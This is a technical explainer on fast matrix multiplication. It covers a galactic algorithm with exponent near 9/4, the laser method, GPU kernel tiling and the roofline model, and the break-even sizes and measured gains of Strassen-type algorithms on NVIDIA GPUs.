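The algorithm in this proof doesn't save even one multiplication over the classical method unless the matrices have more than 10^112 rows. For comparison, the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. The algorithm pads smaller matrices with zeros to the full block, so a matrix with 8,192 rows would take as much computation as one with 10^112.

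The last column gives a low minimum, because the savings from the rounds must also offset a large fixed amount of work, mainly the classical products of the w²-by-w² matrices at the end. At d = 72, the condition holds so narrowly that this takes about 8,400 rounds, and the block side grows to roughly 10^395,000. At d = 142, 96 rounds are enough, and the side is about 10^9,600. Other values of c reduce the side somewhat, but it still has thousands of digits, and removing ε enlarges it further.

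These figures come from one proof, which Pass wrote to be short and self-contained. They aren't lower bounds for every algorithm with a low exponent, and they are easy to improve. At d = 72, for example, Pass's formula for w is based on only one result in 73 having the right form, while the true share is about one in 11. With an exact count, which takes only a few lines, d = 41 already satisfies the condition for beating Strassen, and w falls from 10^110 to about 10^63, but the algorithm is still galactic.

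Shpilka's exposition contains the other explicit algorithm. Doğan and colleagues report in their survey of the follow-up work that Pass's algorithm and Shpilka's each reach every exponent above 9/4, but they give no block size or crossover size for either.

### The laser method and its unused algorithms

Galactic algorithms are not new in this field. From the late 1980s until September 2026, every record for ω came from Strassen's laser method. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams explain in *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* that such algorithms combine a tensor that can be computed in few operations with a proof that the tensor is useful for multiplying matrices.

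Strassen's own example is small enough to write out. Given the numbers x₀, x₁, …, x_q and y₀, y₁, …, y_q, compute the q sums x₀y_i + x_iy₀. Done directly, this takes 2q multiplications. But

(x₀ + εx_i)(y₀ + εy_i) − x₀y₀ = ε(x₀y_i + x_iy₀) + ε²x_iy_i,

and dividing by ε gives the desired sum with an error proportional to ε. The product x₀y₀ is the same for every i, so q + 1 multiplications do the whole job approximately.

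The q sums resemble the product of a 1-by-2 matrix and a 2-by-q matrix, which also takes 2q multiplications, but they are not a matrix product. If they were, q = 3 would give ω < 2.322, because four multiplications would replace six. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, explains the difference. A matrix product needs all the entries of one matrix to come from the same input, but the number with the index i comes from the second input in x₀y_i and from the first in x_iy₀. A 1-by-2 times 2-by-q matrix product can't be computed with fewer than 2q multiplications, even approximately.

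The laser method recovers part of the gain. Strassen nested the problem inside itself many times, combined it with versions in which the inputs and output traded roles, and discarded terms until only separate matrix products remained. With q = 5, this gave ω < 2.479. In 1990, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd refined the method and applied it to a better tensor, lowering the bound to 2.376.

Later researchers kept that tensor and found better ways to discard terms. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists ten improvements since 1990, which together lowered the bound from 2.375477 to 2.371159. They include the August 2026 record from *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont and colleagues, 2026). Li cites a 2015 proof that a broad version of the method cannot get below 2.3078 when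 applied to Coppersmith and Winograd's tensors.

OpenAI found a way to avoid the loss. Li states the new step as a lemma: many terms that share one of the three roles, and whose forms differ only in how they use that role, can be combined into one larger matrix product if the problem is nested often enough. Applying the lemma to Strassen's small problem from the 1980s with q = 3 gives the 2.322 that had seemed out of reach. The 9/4 result comes from applying it to polynomial multiplication instead.

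The laser-method algorithms, with exponents near 2.37, have the same practical weakness as Pass's. Their exponents hold only in the limit of endless nesting, and no one has reported multiplying actual matrices with them. Zadeh's construction starts from a tensor that takes 7^8, or 5.8 million, products, and then takes ever higher powers of it. A computer search over 212,820 parameters chose which terms to keep. Zadeh states that the exponent "does not specify a practical crossover size". The improvement over Dupont and colleagues is a factor of n^0.0000178, which is less than 1% even for matrices with 10^220 rows.

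Constants are hard to find in this literature. When Majdoddin calculated crossover sizes for the 3-SAT algorithm, one step used an earlier fast method for rectangular matrices, and the paper describing that method didn't state its constant.

### What a usable version would need

Pass's block sizes, which make the new idea look hopeless for matrices of ordinary size, come partly from the way the proof reaches exponents near 9/4. Li's lemma has a finite form with much smaller constants. If h terms share a role, 2h runs of the efficient recipe give h separate matrix products.

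If Strassen's problem with q = 3 is nested eight times, one run takes 4^8 = 65,536 multiplications and contains 70 terms of the right form. By the lemma, 140 runs give 70 separate products of an 81-by-70 matrix and a 70-by-81 matrix. That takes about 9.2 million multiplications, 3.5 times fewer than the 32.1 million of the classical method. Strassen's seven products, repeated down to single numbers, use 2.2 times fewer multiplications than the classical method on 64-by-64 matrices. The 3.5-fold reduction is calculated from Li's formulas and does not come from a published algorithm, but the blocks would fit easily into the matrices of DeepSeek-V3.

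The algorithm is still no use in practice, mainly because it is approximate. Its result becomes correct only as ε goes to zero, and the lemma uses powers of ε with exponents in the thousands. The standard way to make it exact is to run it for many values of ε and interpolate, which here would multiply the work by thousands to save a factor of 3.5. Theorists can ignore this extra work because it grows more slowly than the gain when the algorithm is nested repeatedly, but matrices with a few thousand rows are too small for that much nesting. Using one very small ε instead of interpolating would require numbers with thousands of digits.

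A usable version would therefore need a small block identity that is exact or nearly exact. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions* (2026) reports that Oded Schwartz and Eyal Zwecher published an explicit algorithm in 2025 that divides matrices into a 44-by-44 grid. It has the lowest exponent of any exact algorithm with a grid smaller than 1,000 by 1,000. It divides a matrix with 8,192 rows into blocks of about 186 rows, so a program can apply the identity once and then multiply the blocks with the classical method.

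The classical method uses 44³, or 85,184, block products for such a grid. The lower bound that OpenAI proved in November 2026, which makes ω exactly 9/4, rules out any identity with fewer than 4,987 products, but it doesn't show whether any identity comes close to that number. An identity with 10,000 products would have an exponent of 2.43, which is worse than the laser method's, but it would be far more useful to an engineer than the laser method because applying it once would remove 88% of the multiplications.

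Even then, the additions could outweigh the savings. In Strassen's identity, each product involves at most two blocks from either matrix. If each of the 10,000 products instead combined all 1,936 blocks of both matrices, and each block of the answer combined all 10,000 products, these combinations would take about 58 million block additions. For blocks with 186 rows, that is roughly twice the arithmetic that the identity saves. To avoid this, the combinations would have to be sparse or share most of their intermediate sums. Neither the exponent nor the number of products shows whether they do.

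## How a GPU multiplies matrices

Operation counts give every addition and multiplication equal weight. On a GPU, the time an operation takes depends on which circuit carries it out and how far its inputs have to travel. Multiplications inside a large matrix product are exceptionally fast because chip makers and programmers have spent years optimizing hardware and software for them. Any algorithm with a lower exponent has to compete with that speed.

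The B200, a GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, has 148 processors that work in parallel. Each has a few hundred kilobytes of fast memory and tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices directly. The processors share a far larger but slower main memory. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix product. Most AI software uses ready-made matrix kernels from NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. Programmers can write their own with CUTLASS, NVIDIA's collection of parts for building kernels.

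### One product, step by step

Suppose a kernel multiplies two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers. Each matrix takes 134 megabytes. Each processor on a B200 GPU has 228 kilobytes of shared memory, which holds inputs, and 256 kilobytes of Tensor Memory, which mainly holds partial results. The kernel therefore divides the output into tiles small enough to fit in this fast memory. If each tile has 128 by 128 entries, the output has 4,096 tiles, and each processor computes one tile after another.

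One output tile depends on 128 rows of the first matrix and 128 columns of the second, each 8,192 numbers long. These strips are also too large for fast memory, so the kernel cuts each strip into 128 pieces that are 64 numbers long. The steps below follow the kernel in MLC's *Scaling GEMM with Warp Specialization and Clusters*, a chapter of an online book on GPU programming (GEMM means general matrix multiplication).

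1. A copy engine, the Tensor Memory Accelerator or TMA, brings a 128-by-64 tile of the first matrix and a 64-by-128 tile of the second into shared memory. Together they take up 32 kilobytes.

2. The tensor cores multiply the two tiles, using four instructions that each cover a depth of 16.

3. The same instructions add the results to running totals in Tensor Memory, one 32-bit total for each of the 16,384 entries of the output tile. NVIDIA's *tcgen05 MMA Programming Guide* gives the operation as D = A × B + C, where C is the old total and D the new one.

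4. After 128 repetitions the totals are complete. The kernel rounds them to 16 bits and copies the finished tile to main memory.

This is still the classical method. The kernel only changes the order in which it computes the 8,192 products for each output entry. NVIDIA's *Efficient GEMM in CUDA* presents the procedure as the textbook triple loop over rows, columns and depth, split into nested pieces that match the levels of the hardware.

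Each pair of input tiles keeps a processor's tensor cores busy for only about 0.16 microseconds, so they would be idle much of the time if they had to wait for every load. To avoid this, the kernel keeps several pairs of tiles in shared memory. While the tensor cores work on one pair, the copy engine fetches the next, and a separate group of threads writes an earlier output tile back to main memory. The groups signal to one another when a buffer is full and when it is free. Four pairs of input tiles and one output buffer take up 160 of the 228 kilobytes of shared memory, which limits how far ahead the kernel can load.

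Tensor Memory has room for two sets of totals of 128 by 256 entries each, so a kernel can fill one while it empties the other. For large matrices, less overlap can be faster. *ThunderKittens 2.0* (Sul and Ré, 2026) describes a kernel that fills both sets at once, using the same tile of the first matrix for each, and then leaves the tensor cores idle while it empties the sets. It saves more time by loading less data than it loses to the pause, and the change made the 16-bit kernel faster by about 100 trillion operations per second.

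The programmer gau-nernst writes that a Blackwell kernel is conceptually not much different from one for earlier GPUs, although NVIDIA has changed the instructions with each generation. The changes mostly help data keep up with arithmetic. According to *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025), the separate Tensor Memory reduces the load on the registers and shared memory, which the tensor cores relied on before. The copy engine has also become more important. *When and Why to Use TMA* (2026) found that kernels using it had a median speedup of 1.24-fold on the H100 (Hopper, the generation before Blackwell) and 2.12-fold on the B200 (Blackwell) over kernels whose ordinary threads copy the data. Each B200 processor multiplies about twice as fast as an H100 processor, but its threads issue copy instructions at the same rate.

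MLC's chapter also has timings for successive versions of the kernel, all on one B200 with 16-bit matrices and n = 4,096.

| Version | Time (milliseconds) | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Loads and multiplies in turn | 70 | 2 |
| Spreads the output tiles over the processors | 53.6 | 2.6 |
| Uses the copy engine | 0.49 | 280 |
| Gives loading, multiplying and writing back to separate groups of threads | 0.23 | 598 |
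| Lets two processors share input tiles | 0.104 | 1,322 |
| Uses each tile of the second matrix for twice as many rows | 0.094 | 1,462 |
| cuBLAS, for comparison | 0.094 | 1,462 |

Every version does the same 137 billion operations, counting each addition and each multiplication as one, but the last is 744 times as fast as the first. An algorithm that took exactly n^2.25 multiplications would need 1/512 as many as the classical method at this size. The first version is deliberately naive, so no AI company could gain a factor of 744 today, but the speedup shows that running time depends on much more than the number of operations.

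### Reuse, in operations per byte

Tiles help because the GPU uses each number many times after loading it once. Arithmetic intensity measures this reuse as the number of arithmetic operations a kernel does for each byte it moves to or from memory.

A kernel that computes one output entry at a time and reuses none of the numbers it loads must load one number from each matrix for every multiplication and the addition that follows it. It does two operations for every four bytes loaded, an intensity of 0.5. For n = 8,192, it would load 2.2 terabytes over the whole product, although the two input matrices together take up only 0.27 gigabytes.

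A kernel with 128-by-128 output tiles loads 32,768 bytes per step and does 2 × 128 × 128 × 64 operations with them, or about 2.1 million. Its intensity is 64 operations per byte, compared with 0.5 for the kernel without tiles. The tiled kernel uses each number it loads 128 times, because a number from the first matrix contributes to 128 output entries in its row and a number from the second contributes to 128 entries in its column.

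Counting only the inputs, MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* gives the intensity of a square tile as its side divided by the number of bytes per entry. Larger tiles are therefore better as long as they fit. In the fastest version of MLC's kernel, two neighbouring processors together compute an output tile of 512 by 256 entries, with an intensity of 171.

The best possible case is a kernel that reads both matrices from main memory exactly once and writes the result once. A square product takes about 2n³ operations. The three matrices have n² entries each, at two bytes per entry, so the kernel moves 6n² bytes. The intensity is

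2n³ / 6n² = n/3.

For n = 8,192, that is 2,731 operations per byte. The next table compares these cases for the whole product. At 2,000 trillion operations per second, roughly the B200's peak for 16-bit numbers, the arithmetic takes 0.55 milliseconds.

| What the kernel computes at a time | Operations per byte | Data moved | Time to move it at 8 terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 0.5 | 2,200 gigabytes | 275 milliseconds |
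| A tile of 128 × 128 | 64 | 17 gigabytes | 2.1 milliseconds |
| A tile of 512 × 256 | 171 | 6.4 gigabytes | 0.8 milliseconds |
| Everything, with perfect reuse | 2,731 | 0.4 gigabytes | 0.05 milliseconds |

Main memory on the B200 delivers about 8 terabytes per second, which is too slow on its own even with the largest tile in the table. A cache of about 128 megabytes, which all processors share, supplies the rest of the data. Kernels assign output tiles in an order that lets processors working at the same time use many of the same input tiles. One processor fetches a tile from main memory, and the others read it from the cache.

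The cache's bandwidth also limits speed. Sul and Ré measured it at about 21 terabytes per second. A kernel with 128-by-128 tiles has an intensity of 64, so the cache limits it to about 1,340 trillion operations per second, two thirds of the peak, however well it overlaps its steps. Tiles of 512 by 256 raise this limit well above the peak. In practice the margin is smaller, because the B200 consists of two chips joined by a link of 10 terabytes per second, and some of the data has to cross it.

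### The roofline model

The comparison between time for arithmetic and time for moving data works for any kernel. Programmers call the general rule the roofline model:

speed ≤ min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. Computing one entry at a time has an intensity of 0.5, so on a B200 it can't exceed 4 trillion operations per second, or 0.2% of the peak. The memory and arithmetic limits are equal when the intensity is the peak speed divided by the bandwidth. A kernel with a lower intensity is memory-bound, meaning that data movement limits its speed, while one with a higher intensity is compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic does.

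| GPU | Peak in 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Operations per byte where the limits meet | Smallest n for a compute-bound square product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 886 |
| B200 | about 2,000 | 8 | 250 | 750 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 22 | 182 | 545 |

NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second, but that figure is for sparse matrices, which have zeros in a fixed pattern that lets the chip skip half the work. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, gives 989 trillion for ordinary matrices. The B200 values are round numbers from MLC. The values for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, come from NVIDIA specifications reprinted by Wccftech. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the first Rubin systems were starting to reach customers.

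Over these three generations, bandwidth has grown faster than 16-bit arithmetic but more slowly than arithmetic in the smaller number formats that AI developers increasingly use. A Rubin GPU's peak in 8-bit numbers is 17,500 trillion operations per second, and a product must do 795 operations per byte to reach it. An 8-bit number takes half as much space as a 16-bit one, so the intensity of a product also rises, to n/2 if the result is in 16 bits. A square product then needs about 1,600 rows to be compute-bound.

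For a product with sides m, k and n, the same calculation in 16-bit numbers gives an intensity of

1 / (1/m + 1/k + 1/n),

which is always below the shortest side. The large feed-forward product in DeepSeek-V3, 8,192 × 7,168 × 18,432, has an intensity of about 3,170 and is clearly compute-bound. One of the model's experts with 256 tokens reaches 221, slightly below the B200's threshold. With four tokens it reaches only 4, and is memory-bound, as products usually are while a model writes its answers. In attention, comparing 8,192 tokens in one head gives 183 if the kernel writes all the scores to main memory. Specialised attention kernels avoid this by keeping the scores on the chip.

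Saving multiplications can therefore speed up only compute-bound matrix products. In a memory-bound kernel, the tensor cores are already idle part of the time, so giving them less work doesn't shorten the run. An algorithm that saves multiplications in compute-bound products has to compete with kernels that already come fairly close to the GPU's peak speed.

### How close tuned kernels come to the peak

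NVIDIA's *CUTLASS 4.9.0* (2026), the December release of the library, claims "nearly optimal utilization of peak theoretical throughput". Independent measurements are somewhat lower. The next table gives some for square matrix products on a B200. The 8-bit figures come from danielvegamyhre (2026), a programmer who compared a hand-written kernel with cuBLAS on a GPU limited to 1,000 watts. The last column assumes peaks of 2,000 trillion operations per second in 16-bit and 4,000 trillion in 8-bit.

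| Format and source | n | Trillion operations per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, cuBLAS (MLC's chapter on kernels) | 4,096 | 1,462 | 73% |
| 16-bit, through PyTorch (MLC's chapter on measurement) | 4,096 | 1,580 | 79% |
| 8-bit, cuBLAS (danielvegamyhre) | 2,048 | 996 | 25% |
| 8-bit, cuBLAS (danielvegamyhre) | 4,096 | 2,538 | 63% |
| 8-bit, cuBLAS (danielvegamyhre) | 8,192 | 2,692 | 67% |
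| 8-bit, cuBLAS (danielvegamyhre) | 16,384 | 2,571 | 64% |

The second row is from MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance*. The percentages depend on the choice of peak. gauravjain's *Grouped GEMM for Imbalanced Experts on Blackwell* gives a peak of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the B300, a later Blackwell chip. Against that peak, the first two rows would be 65% and 70%. Plushcap's summary of a series by the software company Modular reports a higher speed for a Blackwell kernel on selected matrix shapes, 1,772 trillion operations per second, which is 89% of the rounded peak. On the older H100, the automatically generated kernels in *Tawa* (2025) reach up to 79% of peak in both 16-bit and 8-bit and match cuBLAS.

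For large products, the best kernels reach about 60% to 90% of the peak. The classical method cannot exceed the peak, so better tuning can make these kernels at most about 1.1 to 1.7 times as fast. The best argument for trying a Strassen-type algorithm on a GPU is that it could in principle exceed the peak, if speed is measured as the classical number of operations divided by the running time.

Several things keep kernels below the peak, including processors that sit idle in the last round of tiles. At n = 4,096, MLC's fastest kernel divides the output into 128 tiles of 512 by 256 entries, which 74 pairs of processors compute. All the pairs are busy in the first round, but only 54 have a tile in the second, so about 14% of the available processor time goes unused. At n = 8,192 there are 512 tiles in seven rounds, and the loss is about 1%. At n = 2,048 there are only 32 tiles, which would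 leave more than half the chip idle. A kernel can use smaller tiles at that size, but they reuse less data.

Tiles can also extend past the edge of a matrix. An expert with four tokens fills only four rows of a 128-row tile, and the tensor cores process padding in the rest. Grouping processors can also leave some idle at the start. Sul and Ré found that if a kernel uses groups of four, only 132 of the B200's 148 processors start at once, since some can't be placed in a group of that size.

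Electric power limits the speed of large products. When the tensor cores work at full speed, the chip may exceed its power limit and have to lower its clock rate. For weeks, NVIDIA's kernels seemed to be 100 to 150 trillion operations per second faster than Sul and Ré's when the two used NVIDIA's own test program, because the program rounded the inputs to whole numbers. With rounded inputs, fewer bits change from one operation to the next, so the circuits use less power and the clock stays higher. Sul and Ré estimate that such benchmark choices can change the result by up to 10%. Power may also explain why the 8-bit speed above is slightly lower at n = 16,384 than at 8,192, though the measurements don't isolate the cause. Joubert writes in *The Million Dollar Matrix Multiply* that the alignment of data in memory, the library version and manufacturing differences between individual chips also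 affect measured speed.

Launching a kernel also takes time. In slides from 2019, NVIDIA reported a measured average of 2.7 microseconds per launch on a GPU server of that time. This is about 3% of the 87 microseconds that a 16-bit product with n = 4,096 takes on a B200. With n = 1,024, the arithmetic would take about one microsecond at peak speed, less than the launch. Newer software hides part of the delay by preparing one kernel while the previous one runs. Shan and colleagues still count launches, signals between threads and slow memory access among the fixed delays that limit GPUs on small batches.

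When a model divides its tokens among many experts, the GPU has to compute many matrix products of different sizes, and its speed can fall much further. gauravjain wrote a series of kernels for this case on a B300. The best reached 440 trillion operations per second, about 20% of the peak, when each expert had the same number of tokens, and 357 trillion when the numbers differed. This is one programmer's unfinished project, so experienced teams can probably do better. The first kernel reached only 21 trillion, and all of the 20-fold improvement came from organising the same classical arithmetic better.

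### Fewer multiplications on classical circuits

One tensor-core instruction in MLC's 128-by-128 kernel multiplies a 128-by-16 tile by a 16-by-128 tile, using 262,144 multiplications. The classical method is built into the circuit, so no program can make the instruction compute the whole product with fewer. Other AI chips also use the classical method. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, uses a systolic array, according to Shan and colleagues. This is a grid of circuits that each multiply two numbers, add the result to a sum and pass it on.

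A Strassen-type algorithm can therefore save work only above the tile level. It combines large blocks of the matrices, multiplies the combined blocks with a classical kernel, and combines the results. This adds two kinds of overhead that a count of multiplications does not include.

First, smaller blocks have a lower intensity. At n = 8,192, the blocks in Schwartz and Zwecher's 44-by-44 grid have only about 186 rows. If the kernel reads the combined blocks from main memory and writes each product back, its intensity is 186/3, or 62 operations per byte, which limits a B200 to a quarter of its peak speed. At that speed, the 8.5-fold saving of the hypothetical identity with 10,000 products shrinks to about twofold, even before counting the block additions. Keeping the blocks in the cache would recover some of the loss. A single round of Strassen's method avoids this problem at this size because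 its blocks have 4,096 rows and an intensity of 1,365.

Additions are the second source of delay, and they slow Strassen's method too. In an example from MLC's chapter on measurement, a product with n = 4,096 took 87 microseconds, and a separate kernel then took 11.7 microseconds to replace every negative entry of the result with zero. That kernel does only one operation per entry, about 1/8,000 of the arithmetic in the product, but it has to read and write the whole matrix. Adding two blocks of this size means reading two matrices and writing one, which moves half as much data again, so at the same rate it would take about 18 microseconds. Five such additions would take about as long as one block product, and Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions to reduce the number of block products from eight to seven.

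If the additions ran as separate kernels, they would take far more time than the saved product frees up. The alternative is to merge them into the classical kernel, which can add two blocks while loading its inputs and add one product to several parts of the output while writing back. Kernels already do other small operations during write-back for the same reason. But the copy engine loads tiles unchanged, so the ordinary arithmetic circuits would have to form the sums before the tensor cores can start. The speed gap between these circuits and the tensor cores has grown. The tensor cores' 16-bit peak is about 15 times the ordinary circuits' 32-bit peak on an H100, and about 31 times on a Rubin GPU. The matrix size at which Strassen's method breaks even on a GPU depends largely on how much of this extra work a kernel can do while the multiplications run.

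## What Strassen-type algorithms gain on GPUs

One round of Strassen's method replaces eight block products with seven. If the extra additions took no time, the whole multiplication would take 7/8 of the time, a speedup of 1.14 times. A second round inside each block leaves 49 products out of 64 and raises the maximum speedup to 1.31 times. At n = 8,192, repeating the method down to single numbers would cut the multiplications 5.7-fold, but the blocks would soon become too small to keep the tensor cores supplied with data. GPU programs usually stop after one or two rounds, so the method is faster only if the extra additions take less time than the 12.5% or 23% it saves.

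### What the additions cost

Of Strassen's 18 additions and subtractions, five combine blocks of the first matrix, five combine blocks of the second, and eight put the products together. Shmuel Winograd found a variant that needs only 15 because it reuses intermediate sums. For example, with the first matrix's blocks, it computes c + d, subtracts a from the result, and subtracts that from b. The last step gives a + b − c − d with one operation instead of three.

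These additions hardly matter in a count of operations. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) calculates that one round of Strassen's method takes fewer operations than the classical method once n reaches 16, and one round of Winograd's variant does once n reaches 13. On a GPU, the break-even size can be a thousand times larger, because each addition performs only one operation on the numbers it fetches from memory.

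For n = 8,192, MLC's timings imply that a B200 takes 87 microseconds per block product and about 18 per block addition. The classical method's eight products would then take 696 microseconds. Strassen's seven products and 18 additions would take 609 + 324 = 933 microseconds, 34% longer than the classical method. Winograd's variant would still take 26% longer.

The same comparison gives a break-even size for any chip. Suppose every addition reads two blocks from main memory and writes one back. A block has (n/2)² entries of two bytes each, so 18 additions move 18 × 3 × 2 × (n/2)² = 27n² bytes. The block product that they save would have taken 2(n/2)³ = n³/4 operations. The two times are equal when

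27n² / bandwidth = (n³/4) / peak speed,

which gives n = 108 × peak speed / bandwidth. An H100 can do 295 operations in the time it takes to move a byte, so its break-even size is about 32,000. With Winograd's 15 additions the factor is 90 instead of 108, and the size is about 27,000.

These break-even sizes are slightly too high. A classical kernel that runs at 70% of the peak takes longer to compute the eighth product, so skipping that product saves more time, and Strassen's break-even size on the H100 falls to about 22,000. Some of the blocks may also still be in the cache when an addition needs them, which would lower the break-even size further. But the gain grows slowly above that size. One round of Strassen's algorithm makes the product 7% faster at twice the break-even size and 10% faster at four times.

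Smaller number formats don't help. On an H100, 8-bit numbers halve the data but double the arithmetic speed, so the break-even size stays the same. On a Rubin GPU, peak 8-bit speed is more than four times peak 16-bit speed, so the break-even size rises from about 20,000 to 43,000, even if all the intermediate blocks fit into 8 bits.

### Merging the additions into the kernel

Programmers can avoid much of this traffic by doing the additions while the data is already on the chip. Huang, Yu and van de Geijn (2018), in *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs*, did this on the V100, a GPU two generations older than the H100. All seven of Strassen's products are special cases of one pattern,

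M = (X + Y)(V + W), with M then added to two blocks of the result,

where some of the terms may be missing or have a minus sign. Their kernel loads a tile of X and the matching tile of Y, adds the two, and stores only the sum in shared memory. It does the same with V and W, and multiplies the two sums as an ordinary kernel would. When the output tile is complete, the kernel adds it to both blocks of the result before discarding it.

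This way the sums never go to main memory, so the method needs no extra storage there. But the kernel reads up to twice as much input and needs more registers to hold it. When two rounds are merged this way, a product can combine four blocks of each matrix, and Huang and colleagues found that none of the available tile sizes reused the data enough to make up for that. They instead merged only the inner round and did the outer round with separate additions.

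Merging lowered the break-even size on the V100 to 1,536, from 7,168 for the best earlier program. But this was for 32-bit numbers, which the V100 multiplies on its ordinary arithmetic circuits at up to 15.7 trillion operations per second. Its tensor cores reach 125 trillion with 16-bit inputs, but the memory is no faster for them. With separate additions, the formula above gives a break-even size of about 15,000 for the tensor cores and, adjusted for four-byte numbers, about 3,800 for the ordinary circuits.

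Tensor cores also make the merging harder. When a kernel with 128-by-128 tiles forms sums for both input matrices, it does one extra addition for every 128 operations of the product. That was under 1% of the work on the V100, where the same circuits did both. On an H100, the additions have to run on the ordinary circuits, whose 32-bit peak is a fifteenth of the tensor cores' speed. That peak counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, so additions alone run at half of it. The sums therefore take about 23% as long as the product on an H100, and 48% as long on a Rubin GPU. A kernel can hide this time by adding and multiplying simultaneously, but it then has to move the data through the ordinary threads, which the copy engine was meant to avoid.

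One reason for the high overhead is that the merged kernel repeats each sum for every output tile that needs it. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), developed mainly at the Chinese company Tencent, compromises by forming the sums in a separate pass that reads each input only once. This pass loads matching pieces of the four blocks of a matrix, computes all seven combinations from them, and writes those to main memory. A second kernel then multiplies the combinations and adds each product to the result while the product is still on the chip.

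For square 16-bit matrices, reading one input takes 2n² bytes and writing its seven combinations takes 3.5n². The total for both inputs and the result is 13n² bytes, compared with 27n² when the additions are done separately. This lowers the factor in the break-even formula from 108 to 52. If one matrix contains the weights of a finished model, the program can compute that matrix's combinations once and store them, which lowers the factor to 30. The stored combinations take up 75% more memory than the weights.

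| GPU and number format | Operations per byte | Break-even n, separate additions | Grouped additions | Grouped, weights combined in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 17 | 3,800 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| V100, 16-bit, tensor cores | 139 | 15,000 | 7,200 | 4,200 |
| H20, 16-bit | 37 | 4,000 | 1,900 | 1,100 |
| H100, 16-bit | 295 | 32,000 | 15,000 | 8,900 |
| B200, 16-bit | 250 | 27,000 | 13,000 | 7,500 |
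| Rubin, 16-bit | 182 | 20,000 | 9,500 | 5,500 |

The H20 is an H100-generation chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. Its arithmetic is much slower than the H100's, peaking at 148 trillion operations per second, but its memory is faster, delivering 4 terabytes per second. This combination makes it unusually well suited to Strassen's method.

For rectangular matrices, Zhu and colleagues give a condition that a program can check before choosing an algorithm. Let the product have M rows, N columns and a shared dimension K. If the combinations of both inputs have to be computed, one round of Strassen's method pays off when

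(1/4) / (2.75/M + 2.75/N + 1/K) > peak speed / memory speed,

with the memory speed in numbers per second instead of bytes. Combining the weights in advance removes the term with M. The 2.75 comes from reading a matrix once and writing seven blocks, each a quarter of its size.

DeepSeek-V3's largest feed-forward product has M = 8,192, N = 18,432 and K = 7,168. The left side is about 400, while an H100 requires 590 and a B200 requires 500, so Strassen's method would slow both down. Combining the weights in advance raises the left side to 866, and the method then gains about 4% on an H100 and nearly 6% on a B200, assuming the products run at peak speed. For one of the model's experts with 256 tokens, the left side is only 169 even with the weights combined in advance. That is enough for an H20, which requires 74, but not for an H100 or B200.

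### Measured gains

Strassen-type algorithms sped up matrix multiplication on GPUs before tensor cores existed. In *Strassen's Matrix Multiplication on GPUs*, Li, Ranka and Sahni (2011) reported that four rounds of Strassen's method were 32% faster than NVIDIA's 32-bit matrix kernel on a C1060, and Winograd's variant 33% faster. The theoretical limit for four rounds is 71%. On the V100, Huang and colleagues gained up to 11% over cuBLAS with one round, close to the limit of 14%, and 19% with two rounds at n = 20,480. Both results are for 32-bit arithmetic. A developer who could accept 16-bit inputs would have gained far more from the V100's tensor cores, which were eight times as fast.

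In 2022 Google's DeepMind drew new attention to the subject with AlphaTensor, an AI system that searches for block identities. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes the search as a single-player game. The game starts from the three-dimensional table of numbers that represents a matrix product. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. A neural network learns from earlier games which moves are promising.

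AlphaTensor found a way to multiply a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 matrix with 76 multiplications, compared with 80 for the previous best method and 100 for the classical one. For two 4-by-4 matrices, it found a method that uses 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for two rounds of Strassen's method. But the 47-multiplication method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and AI models don't use that arithmetic to multiply their matrices.

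The DeepMind team also changed AlphaTensor's reward from the number of moves to the measured running time on a particular chip. AlphaTensor then found algorithms that multiplied large matrices faster than human-designed ones on the same hardware. This advantage doesn't seem to carry over well to the matrix shapes in language models. In 16-bit arithmetic on the H20, Zhu and colleagues found that their own system was 7.5% faster than cuBLAS and 20.5% faster than AlphaTensor's implementation, which implies that AlphaTensor's was about 11% slower than cuBLAS on average. It beat the chip's peak speed on a few very large products and often lost to the classical method on small ones.

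FalconGEMM uses identities from AlphaTensor's published collection, so the identities weren't the problem. Its advantage comes from its kernels and from a rule for when to use the identities. For each matrix shape, it estimates how long each identity with grids of two to five blocks per side would take, and uses the classical method if none is likely to be faster.

Zhu and colleagues tested 960 products by combining each of 24 weight matrices from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5 and the video model HunyuanVideo with 40 input sizes from 512 to 20,480 rows. The averages in the table below include cases where the system selected the classical method. When it selected a Strassen-type algorithm, the average gain was about 11% on the H20 and 17% on the A100, which came between the V100 and the H100.

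*Compiling Strassen-like Matrix Multiplication Algorithms to Fast CUDA Kernels* (Jangda, 2026) tests SubCuber, a compiler that generates kernels for Strassen-type algorithms, on the A100 and on the H200, an H100 with faster memory. SubCuber was up to 12% faster than cuBLAS and CUTLASS with one round and up to 22% faster with two. Earlier programs for Strassen's method were at most 8% and 16% faster in the same tests.

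| Source | GPU and format | Baseline | Algorithm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | V100, 32-bit | cuBLAS | Strassen, one round | up to 11%, from n = 1,536 |
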